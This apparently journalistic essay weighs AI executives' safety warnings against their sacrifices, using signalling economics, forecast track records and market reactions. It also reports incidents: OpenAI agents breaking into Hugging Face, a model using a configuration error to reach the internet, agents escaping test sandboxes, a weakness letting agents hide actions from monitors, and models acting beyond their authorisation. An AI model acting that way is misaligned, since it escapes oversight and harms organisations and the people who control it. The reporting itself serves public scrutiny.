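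Sceptics and people who fear AI both want more data. One sceptic complained that METR's report on Anthropic "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who fears that AI could soon overpower humanity, asked for far more concrete evidence. Anthropic had removed the most important evidence from the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing that evidence could have helped competitors speed up their AI research.

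## What the speakers gave up and what they kept

Outsiders can check what a chief executive has done about his own warnings, but not whether he believes them. Economists have worked out when a person's actions are better evidence of his beliefs than his words are.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an expert who knows something a listener doesn't and gives up nothing by telling him whatever he likes. The listener then decides what to do. Economists call this cheap talk, and how much the listener can learn from it depends on how closely his interests match the expert's.

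Suppose an expert knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the listener at first thinks every value equally likely. The listener wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, but the expert wants them 10 points stricter. He can't credibly give an exact number, because he would always have a reason to raise it. At most, he can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. If he says "below", the listener sets the rules at 15, the middle of that range. If he says "above", the listener sets them at 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the expert wants rules at 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so neither message suits him better. When the danger is lower he prefers to say "below", and when it is higher he prefers to say "above", so he tells the truth. If he wanted the rules at least 25 points stricter than the listener does, he couldn't credibly convey anything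 about the danger.

An executive whose company gains from alarm is in much the same position as this expert. His listeners may learn that he considers AI unusually dangerous, but they shouldn't read much into whether he puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or 25%.

Michael Spence used education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) to explain how people can communicate by doing something expensive. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by $100,000. It costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort, but a weaker student $150,000 because he has to work much harder. Only the able student gains from the degree, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful.

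A costly signal shows sincerity only if sincere people find it worth sending and insincere people don't. A promoter and a believer who each give up $2m lose the same amount of money, but the believer gets something he wants in return, such as an easier conscience or the freedom to speak. Giving up $2m would reveal little about a billionaire, who would hardly miss it.

A loss or risk also has to be voluntary to show what a speaker believes. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in 2026 and that police found an anti-AI document on the suspect. Altman did not choose that danger, so it is not evidence of his beliefs.

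### A worked example

A sacrifice can reveal more about a speaker's sincerity than a warning does, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Imagine 2,000 speakers, half of whom sincerely fear AI and half of whom only want to promote it. Suppose 80% of the sincere speakers and 60% of the promoters warn about AI. Then 57% of those who warn are sincere. Now suppose 30% of the sincere speakers who warn go on to make a large sacrifice, but only 3% of the promoters who warn do. Then 93% of those who make the sacrifice are sincere.

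| | Sincere | Promoters | Chance that a speaker in this group is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Those who warn | 800 | 600 | 57% |
| Those who warn and make a large sacrifice | 240 | 18 | 93% |
| Those who warn and make no large sacrifice | 560 | 582 | 49% |

A warning alone raises the chance that a speaker is sincere only from 50% to 57%, because promoters warn nearly as often as believers. If the speaker also makes a sacrifice, the chance rises to about 93%, because believers make sacrifices ten times as often as promoters.

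In the example, learning that a speaker kept his money lowers the probability that he is sincere only from 57% to 49%, because most sincere people also keep theirs. Keeping the money is therefore weak evidence of cynicism. Critics who treat an executive's shares as proof that he doesn't mean what he says overstate this evidence.

How strongly a sacrifice suggests sincerity depends heavily on how rare such sacrifices are among promoters. If 15% of promoters would make the same sacrifice, perhaps for fame or another well-paid job, the chance that the speaker is sincere would be about 73% instead of 93%.

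These figures are evidence about whether the speakers were sincere. They do not show whether the warning is true, because people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation that is going wrong "exit" and staying to change it "voice". Voice tends to work better when the organisation fears that people will leave. But the people who care most may leave first, and the organisation then loses the critics it most needs.

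Hirschman also considered officials who disliked America's war in Vietnam but stayed in the government because they thought they could do more good there. Such a person can always find a reason to stay, since the worse the policy becomes, the more the government seems to need him. AI leaders who say they must keep building to restrain the race face the same temptation. Unlike a dissatisfied customer who switches to another shop, a researcher who resigns over a threat to everyone still has to live with it.

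OpenAI used to make departing employees risk their equity if they wanted to stay free to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in 2024 that its departure agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, she wrote that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many people, the shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

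Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). The company then told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and it removed the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork.

Later that year, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a "right to warn". TIME reported that they wanted protection from reprisals and a way to raise concerns anonymously. Such protection would make a warning weaker evidence of sincerity, because the speaker would risk less by giving it. The public would still gain if more people spoke up, because their direct knowledge of the models matters more than their courage.

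### What individuals gave up

Published figures exist for only some of the people who distanced themselves from their companies. Forbes reported in 2018 what Brian Acton gave up when he left Facebook over advertising, and TIME published a figure for Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described the terms on which Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) described what he later promised to give away. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' shares at the price investors paid in the last private funding round.

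| Person | Gave up or risked | Kept | Source of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Acton, WhatsApp | About $850m in unvested Facebook shares | A fortune from the sale of WhatsApp | Forbes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | His job, with no known loss of shares | His share of the $44m that Google paid for his company | No figure for what he gave up |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Risked about $2m in vested equity | The equity, after OpenAI changed its policy | TIME |
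| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months later | OpenAI shares, which he has promised to give away | Neither sum disclosed (Mills; The Standard) |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Nothing yet, but they have pledged about $79bn | Their posts, voting control and shares worth about $99bn | Sataua |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Nothing known | His post as chief executive | He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no OpenAI equity |

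Kokotajlo's case comes closest to the costly signal in the worked example. He wrote online that the equity probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If TIME's figure is also right, he expected to be left with at most about $350,000. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a little afraid of media attention. A promoter would have little reason to give up so much money for the freedom to criticise the product.

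Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, but this hardly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose it when he made his choice. He was still not completely free to speak, because he was bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

Acton gave up more than 400 times as much money as Kokotajlo risked, but he was already a billionaire. If he kept $3bn, for example, he gave up about 22% of what he would otherwise have had. Forbes reported that his contract might have let him claim the shares, because Facebook was pursuing advertising without his consent. Facebook disputed this, and he chose not to fight. He may therefore have given up a doubtful legal claim to $850m rather than a certain $850m, but that is still a lot to abandon for someone who cared only about money.

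Hinton gave up less by resigning. He was 75 and told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might have retired soon anyway. He did give up some influence inside Google. His public regret over work that had made him famous is better evidence of his sincerity, although it cost him no money.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares start to vest after six. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Someone merely tired of the job could have waited two more months and left with the first shares, so Coxon's decision not to wait is good evidence that he thought the matter urgent. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

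Coxon still stood to gain from OpenAI's valuation because he kept the shares he had earned there. At Stanford University in November, a political scientist asked him why he had not given them up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything.

After people ridiculed him on social media, Coxon promised to give the full value of the shares to unnamed AI safety organisations. The pledge is weaker evidence than his departure, because keeping the money had become embarrassing and he has not yet paid. But his frankness at Stanford is hard to reconcile with the theory that he was posing as a martyr for publicity.

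Coxon was unsure whether he should have left. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. He also claimed that AI companies pay "lip service" to slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If this is true, the threat of exit has led executives to talk about slowing down, as Hirschman would expect, but not yet to do it.

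Each of Anthropic's founders held about 240 million shares, worth about $14bn before the company's stock-market listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. If they kept their promise to give away 80%, each would still have almost $3bn at that price. Anthropic told investors that the pledges were voluntary and revocable, and the timing and recipients remain undecided. Until the founders hand over the money, their promise is closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal, though breaking a public promise would damage their reputations.

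If the founders do give the money away, that will be better evidence that they don't want to be extremely rich than that they fear losing control of AI. Amodei proposed the pledge as a response to inequality, and wrote that AI could concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society". Someone could share that concern about wealth and still think the danger of extinction negligible.

The founders have also arranged to keep their power. They hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, through a company they own together. Sataua points out that a founder can give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how that company votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

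Anthropic's founders may have kept their voting power because they sincerely fear a careless successor, or because they want power. It is impossible to distinguish these motives by looking at money, because the founders have promised to give most of theirs away. A better test is whether they would use their votes to slow Anthropic when outside shareholders wanted it to speed up.

Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI in 2023 made it harder to accuse him of warning about AI to raise the value of his own shares. It also meant he had no large stake in the company to give up. He would have to risk his position instead, and he has kept it.

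### What the companies gave up

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, the company explained in *Path to Astra*. Nolan reported that on the same day OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

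The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that its pause had ended, so for about three weeks the public and its rivals could easily have believed it was continuing. A company's own announcements can therefore do little to reassure competitors who would slow down only if they knew that others had.

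During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

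In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

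The companies had other reasons for most of these acts besides fear of superintelligence:

| Act | Security failure | Legal exposure | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Strong: its agents had attacked another company | Strong: the victim could have sued | Some: customers want agents they can control |
| OpenAI's September pause | Strong: a model had reached the internet | Strong: OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents | Some: another attack could have cost it customers |
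| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Some: the problem appeared in tests | Strong: the model might have harmed customers or strangers | Strong: an agent that exceeds its orders is a faulty product |
| Anthropic's paused environments | Strong: its models had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests | Strong: the affected organisations could have sued | Some: Anthropic sells itself as the careful company |

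Any competent company would probably have paused to repair its systems after such failures. If, in the worked example, 90% of sincere leaders and 85% of promoters would pause training after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a pause would raise the chance that a leader who had warned about AI was sincere only slightly, from 57% to about 59%.

The pauses were still a sacrifice. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and OpenAI's leaders have said that the September pause hurt the company competitively. But they ended it once the repairs were finished. The pause would have been much better evidence of their wider fears if they had extended it until they solved a problem outside ordinary security work, such as the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring that Jakub Pachocki described.

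Shelving a finished model may cost more, because the company has already paid to train it and loses the sales. But by 19 November OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks after the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that the two models scored equally on one broad index of capability. Both companies therefore stayed at the frontier through the autumn when their leaders asked the industry to slow down.

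Acts that no accident forced on a company are better evidence. For example, Anthropic has an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop its successors, though two weeks is a short delay. The company gave up more when Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Gizmodo, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic may have gained goodwill among its staff and other customers, but it lost a powerful client and risked the government's hostility. The refusal concerned how people use AI, so it is stronger evidence that Amodei is sincere about misuse than that he is sincere about machines escaping control.

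### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

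The more obvious reason for this change is commercial, because a company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals. Lawyers might also have advised Anthropic to drop a public promise it could break, but no security failure explains the change. It doesn't show that Amodei's fears are false or insincere, since it also fits the argument that a worried leader will race if he expects others to race. But it does show that a voluntary promise is poor evidence of what a company will do when keeping it becomes expensive, so anyone who had trusted Anthropic more because of the pledge should have trusted it less after February.

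The new condition can at least be tested, because Anthropic could no longer blame competition once it had a significant lead. But the company has a reason to count only a very large lead as significant, so an outside judge would have to decide whether its lead qualified.

The share-sale documents that Anthropic published on 26 October include about 94 pages of risks. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company told investors its models might act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic also warned that damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. Companies routinely list risks when they sell shares, so these disclosures are weak evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings.

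Mowshowitz closely read the documents Anthropic wrote for shareholders and found that they mention existential risk only briefly and mostly treat alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic also understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This counts against the theory that the company uses the fear of extinction to attract shareholders. It also makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would accept large losses to avoid the danger, unless it was hiding that willingness from the shareholders who would share the losses.

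According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also made clear to investors that it would not slow down alone. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The day after the share sale, protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on such work. Coxon, who was also there, told AFP that the company should refuse to do it.

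## How the leaders' earlier predictions turned out

A speaker's sacrifices cannot show whether his warning is true, but his record as a forecaster is some guide.

A forecaster can be wrong about when something will happen or about what will happen. Warning of a real danger five years too early still helps people prepare for it, while misunderstanding the danger may lead them to prepare for the wrong thing.

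| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | The US has about 10% more radiologists, and too few | Mostly kind |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could misuse GPT-2 for fake news, spam and abuse | None | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Timing, if any |
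| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | Missed | Timing at least |
| Amjad Masad of Replit, before September 2024 | Working software agents might not arrive this decade | End of the decade | Replit launched one in September 2024 | Timing (too late) |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Timing (too early) |
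| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | US unemployment is 4% | Still open |

### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, but he added that it might take ten. According to the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, nobody on stage disagreed.

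The profession grew instead. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, and 1,470 vacancies had been open for more than 60 days, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow another 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

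These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than a radiologist. Medicare and Medicaid, America's public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, so radiologists would keep that work even if software did it better.

Hinton's larger mistake was to generalize from a prediction about one task to a whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. AI has added to their work because it helped make scans cheaper and faster, so doctors ordered more of them. Hinton later admitted that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had expected faster progress, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thinks he was right about the general direction.

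### GPT-2 and Musk's dates

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the full version because it was concerned about malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. Amodei co-wrote the paper describing the model, so the warning is part of his record too. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

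OpenAI said only that people could misuse GPT-2 and gave no date, so nobody can strictly judge whether the warning was right. Delaying the model's full release may also have prevented some misuse. Criminals later used language models for phishing and fake content, but those models were much more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI was roughly right about the kinds of misuse but worried about them too early.

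Musk told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, after which things would get "unstable or weird", according to The Independent. No AI system fitted that description by July 2025. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). He didn't say how to test this, but OpenAI's agents still needed human help with many longer tasks in September 2026, so it is hard to believe that AI was already smarter than every individual person at the end of 2025.

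By July 2026 Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In his first prediction, in 2020, he also gave a date about five years away, but for the weaker claim that a machine would be smarter than people. If a machine smarter than all people combined appears in 2031, his 2020 prediction will have been wrong only about the timing.

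### Software agents and AI-written code

Masad, who runs the software-tools company Replit, expected slower progress than there was. *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he once thought a working software agent, which builds a program from a plain-language request, might not be possible this decade. A new Anthropic model then made one possible in 2024. Masad said he had known it was coming but not "this fast". Albergotti paraphrases the earlier prediction without dating it, so it is unclear how long Masad held that view.

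In May 2025 he made a bolder prediction, that in "a year, 18 months" start-ups might be able to run an entire company without hiring engineers (Jones, 2025, *AI coding startup Replit CEO says companies soon won't need software developers*). The 18 months ended in November 2026. Scoring the claim would require counting the companies that sell software without employing an engineer and deciding how many are enough.

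In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta and other companies would probably have AI that year that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes him. His forecast is similarly hard to score because he did not say how much of an engineer's job the AI had to do. Besides writing code, mid-level engineers help decide what to build and deal with colleagues.

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The institute published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

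Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was right that AI would write far more of the code, but his dates were too early, even for his own company. Some start-ups were ahead of Anthropic. Jones reports that a quarter of the companies in Y Combinator's winter 2025 class had generated nearly all their code with AI. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, and if he meant everyone's, his prediction was further off.

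He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. A year or two is a small error for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it is longer than the period he allowed for the 90% prediction.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, then starts using AI, which writes another 400. AI now writes 80% of the code, although the programmer writes as much as before. Amodei had allowed for something like this. He said that programmers would be more productive as long as they still had to do some parts of the work, but he expected AI to take over those parts eventually.

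### Office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned, in Axios' paraphrase, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. The prediction can't be proven wrong before May 2030, and perhaps not even then, because he warned only of what could happen.

Amodei's emphasis has shifted several times since. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". That May he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. By June he was again warning of significant and lasting job losses. His May 2025 figures are the fairest basis for judging his predictions because they are the most specific.

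The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). To reach 10% by May 2030, it would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year. Recessions have raised it faster, so Amodei's figure is still possible, but no such rise has begun.

The overall unemployment rate could hide job losses among office workers, because the AI boom also creates jobs. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, helped by the building of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). But Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among workers in other jobs. He noted, though, that hiring of young people in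 the most exposed jobs had slowed. His finding is harder to dismiss as company promotion because it contradicts his chief executive's prediction.

The best evidence for Amodei's prediction concerns these young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, far less than the half in Amodei's prediction. Employment in the other three fifths had grown by about 10%, so employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap had been 15% in July 2025.

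Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and came mostly from reduced hiring. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the losses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

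### Rival explanations for the young workers' gap

Remote work may explain much of the fall in hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that inexperienced staff are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, so companies hire fewer of them. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler considered AI and remote work separately, each seemed to predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained but that of AI mostly disappeared.

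*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel 2026) attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates to remote work. Their unemployment rate rose modestly, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25.

Interest rates are another possible explanation. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off. The change followed the rise in American interest rates, and once they accounted for that rise, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Their records end in October 2025 and cover only people who claim unemployment insurance, which many new graduates cannot do. They therefore also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates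 from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs less often than earlier classes had.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answer that the gap they found remains when they control for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening after interest rates peaked. The continued widening is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single lasting drop in hiring could widen the gap for up to four years. If companies permanently hired fewer young people from late 2022, the number in work would fall gradually as those hired earlier turned 26 and left the age group.

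The two sides also used different measures. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank has concluded that the evidence is not yet enough to attribute the pattern specifically to AI or to remote work. Young office workers are having a harder time, as Amodei predicted, but AI's contribution is unknown.

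### How the choice of cases can mislead

Six predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and these six are not a random sample. People remember confident predictions that fail, and Hinton's prediction would be less famous if he had been right. Cautious forecasters often give no date, which makes their predictions harder to prove wrong.

Successful predictions get less attention than failed ones. In his March 2025 talk, Amodei recalled expecting in 2019 that within five years language models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened, though he chose an example that reflected well on him.

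More of the wrong predictions in the table put events too early than too late. This would be expected if leaders exaggerated the speed of progress to sell AI, but also if the table lists predictions whose deadlines have passed. A prediction for 2045 can only turn out wrong by 2026 if the event comes early, as Masad's software agents did. A fairer test would collect every dated prediction that leaders and sceptics made in a given period before checking how any of them turned out.

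### Why nobody can score an extinction warning yet

The leaders' record is a good reason to distrust the dates they predict. It is much weaker evidence about their warnings of extinction, because a leader who gives a small chance of disaster is also predicting that it probably won't happen.

Take a 10% risk over ten years, close to the figure that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through all ten years is 90%, and:

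- the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1%;
- the chance of three uneventful years is 0.9^(3/10), or about 97%.

Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% a decade or zero. After three uneventful years, they should lower the probability that the risk is real only from 50% to 49%, and after ten, to 47%. Uneventful early years are even weaker evidence if the danger grows as AI improves, because most of the risk then comes later.

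Bolder warnings are easier to test. If someone thought it equally likely that AI posed no risk and that, as a warning claimed, it had a 50% chance of causing extinction within three years, then after three years without extinction they should lower the probability that the warning was right from 50% to 33%.

Meteorologists can check their forecasts of a 10% chance of rain because they make hundreds of them, and rain should follow about one in ten. Hubinger's forecast about human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to confirm it.

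### Predictions that can be tested sooner

Some of the events that the leaders expect on the way to losing control of AI are easier to check. One is that AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research. The latest estimate, a rough one that METR made in November 2026, is that development at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

This comes close to the predicted doubling but may fall short of it. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on a fixed test and now gains 20. If AI accounts for 6 of the extra 10 points, the company would have gained 14 without it, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.4. AI would have doubled the pace only if it accounted for all 10 extra points.

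METR's reading also comes from one company and a short period. A similar inspection of OpenAI would be especially useful, because Jakub Pachocki thinks automation has mattered less there. If inspectors at several companies found that AI had caused a doubling that lasted at least a year, the worried leaders would have been right about an important step in their argument. If the speed-up faded as the easier tasks ran out, they would have been wrong, at least for now.

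Another useful measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete. Frank and his colleagues cite estimates that the length of task a model can finish with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Those rates amount to roughly threefold and sixteenfold growth per year. However, METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths beyond about 16 hours, so it needs harder tasks to tell whether the faster trend has continued.

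Several predictions come due in the next few years:

- By July 2027, McCrory does not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably.
- Between March and September 2027, according to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet with a botnet.
- Between March 2027 and March 2029, Amodei expects models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields, able to do any work that a person can do remotely. In 2025 he was 70% to 80% confident of this.

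Amodei's last prediction gives a probability as well as a date, so it could be part of a proper track record. If he made 20 such predictions at 75% confidence, about 15 should come true. One failure would not show that he was overconfident, but ten out of 20 would be strong evidence of it.

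## What investors did

Investors have to decide every day what AI companies are worth, before they can know whether the leaders' predictions are right. Their trades are stronger evidence of what they think of the warnings than their public statements, because they can lose a lot of money on a bad purchase but risk little by criticizing a company. This limits how much can be inferred from Michael Burry and Steve Eisman's accusation that the companies exaggerated the danger.

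### Two plans to sell shares

Anthropic and OpenAI had both prepared to list on the stock market before their leaders called for a slower pace. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had given regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents, which left it free to list or not. That month PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, assessed Anthropic at a valuation of $965bn. Its analysts wanted to know who would control Anthropic, and whether Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would keep the power to outvote other shareholders.

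OpenAI raised $122bn in March. When it announced its own draft IPO filing on 8 June, it warned that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she did not rule out an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

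Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because the company had so much to do on safety and alignment, Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). But Friar had pointed to 2027 a month earlier, and OpenAI could afford to wait because of its March funding. Safety may explain why Altman ruled out the last months of 2026, but the delay required little sacrifice from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of his fears.

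Anthropic went ahead with its listing, and the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) notes that chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown did not appear to affect it. Altman agreed with Amodei about the pace of AI but ruled out an IPO for OpenAI in 2026.

### The first trading day after the essay

Amodei's September essay appeared on a Saturday, so Monday 14 September was the first day on which investors could respond on the stock market. Economists measure the effect of such news with an event study. They estimate how strongly a share usually moves with the market, work out the return this predicts for the day, and subtract it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return:

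abnormal return = actual return − (usual sensitivity to the market × the market's return)

Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1%, the share should fall 1.5%. If the share falls 4% instead, its abnormal return is minus 2.5 percentage points.

On 14 September the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%. The table below uses that figure and share prices from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, and The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The two sensitivities to the index are assumptions. A proper study would estimate each share's sensitivity from months of daily prices.

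| Share or index | Actual return | Abnormal return if sensitivity is 1.5 | Abnormal return if sensitivity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.7 points | −2.4 points |
| PHLX index of chipmakers | −5.9% | −5.2 points | −4.9 points |
| SpaceX, which also develops AI | −2.0% | −1.3 points | −1.0 point |
| Adobe (software) | +5.3% | +6.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Autodesk (software) | +7.8% | +8.5 points | +8.8 points |

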